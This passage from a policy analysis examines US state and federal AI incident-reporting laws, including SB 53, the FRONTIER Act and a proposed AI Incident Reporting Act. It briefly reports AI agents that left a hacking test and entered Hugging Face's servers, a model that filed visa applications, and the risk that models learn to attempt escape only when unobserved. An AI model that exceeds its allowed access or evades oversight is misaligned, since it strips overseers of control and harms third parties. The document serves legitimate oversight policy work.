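Anthropic told the federal government by October 9, though it had no clear duty to do so. That may have been sooner than California's deadline would have required. Anthropic took months to notice the applications, and none of the deadlines would have shortened that time.

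### How a federal protocol would fit with state law

If Michael's protocol simply added another reporting duty, a lab whose agent seriously injured someone might have to notify a federal office, three states and the EU, each with its own deadline. California and New York already provide a way to avoid some of this duplication.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rule. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to the state. A lab that declares its intention to follow the federal standard, and does so, satisfies California's reporting duty. New York's version works the same way, except that the lab must send the state a copy of each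 federal report when it files the report.

This could give a voluntary federal protocol some legal force. Guidance documents normally aren't binding, but a lab that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would violate California law and could face a $1 million penalty. The task force could get an enforceable reporting duty without going to Congress, though only for labs that opted in. Labs would have a reason to opt in if one federal report could replace two state ones.

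Michael would have to publish a suitable document first, because California couldn't designate a private understanding with the labs or a list of phone numbers. A protocol with a narrower definition than the state's, or with no deadline, probably wouldn't count as substantially equivalent. The protocol should qualify easily if it covered break-ins and near misses as well as the state's four categories, and asked for a first notice within 24 hours.

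New York's requirement for copies could cause problems when an incident involves secret information. The NSA, for example, would not want a state financial regulator to receive a report about a weakness in military cryptography. Under an unusual clause, California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon could therefore use a contract to bar a lab from telling California about a particular kind of incident. That would be sensible for real military secrets, but officials could also use it to hide embarrassing failures from the state.

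California's SB 53 also lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government but doesn't require them to, and a report that takes 15 days to reach the state is too late to serve as an early warning. Arnold and Llerena criticize some states for restricting the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, which may contain the information that matters most for national security. SB 53 doesn't list those assessments among the documents that officials may forward. New York lets its office share both the assessments and incident reports.

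### Federal attempts to override state laws

The administration and some members of Congress have wanted to replace state AI laws with a single federal approach, but the laws still stand. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and apparently no court has blocked the reporting duty in SB 53.

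The most ambitious bill was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. The override could apply to all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organization, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, partly because it considered the override too broad.

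In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The word "new" might exempt SB 53 but could lead to a dispute over the New York and Illinois laws, which their governors had signed but which hadn't taken effect.

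The bill would also change what a lab risks by reporting. The government could restrict a frontier model in an emergency, but the developer could demand a quick hearing at which officials would have to justify the order. Officials could not use any other federal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer impose export controls on that ground within hours, as they did to Anthropic in June. A lab might be more willing to warn the government if it knew it could get a hearing.

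### Should Congress create a reporting duty?

Thallam suggested in Lawfare that Congress set up a reporting regime. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which Thallam coauthored, had earlier proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. The case for mandatory reporting is stronger after this year's delays, because a voluntary system is most likely to miss the incidents a lab would most like to keep quiet.

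Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June that would create such a duty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, and less if a serious danger was imminent or continuing. Developers would have to report:

- models that try to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorized access
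- theft of model weights, and attempts with a credible chance of success
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction
- models that, without prompting, show they can greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious security implications
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming serious

This list matches the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. OpenAI's staff traced an alert about misbehaving agents on June 27. If the bill had been in force and covered the models, a report would have been due by July 4, a week before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The bill exempts behavior that a test is designed to provoke, so OpenAI could have objected that it was running a hacking test, but that test was not supposed to give agents open access to the internet. The visa applications might also qualify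 if the model got around limits on sending forms.

Moran's bill also addresses much of what labs fear about reporting. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the lab in court, and governments could not use it to regulate or punish the lab, except for breaking the reporting law itself. Victims could still sue using evidence they found elsewhere. A lab that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day the violation continued, or up to $60 million over 30 days.

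The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the requirement but warns that a fall in reports could be misleading. Reports would fall if a developer stopped its models from trying to escape, but also if it accidentally trained them to try only when nobody is watching. Officials would need independent tests to tell which had happened.

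Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and records no action since June 25, when the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bills don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will expire, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

Kupor objects to any such statute because, he told Curi, fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. SB 53 partly supports his objection. Its drafters used computing power as a proxy for danger, yet a small model with access to live websites caused the incident that alarmed the White House. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, but legislators would still have to adopt them.

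Moran's bill avoids much of this problem by letting the Commerce Department decide which models to cover and add new kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena favor giving an agency similar flexibility. The drawback is delay, as with CIRCIA, which Congress passed in March 2022, leaving the details to CISA. More than four years later, companies apparently still don't have to report under it. Congress could instead write a short list that takes effect immediately and let the Commerce Department extend it. The list would cover stolen weights and agents that enter other people's systems, which officials will want to hear about however much the technology changes.
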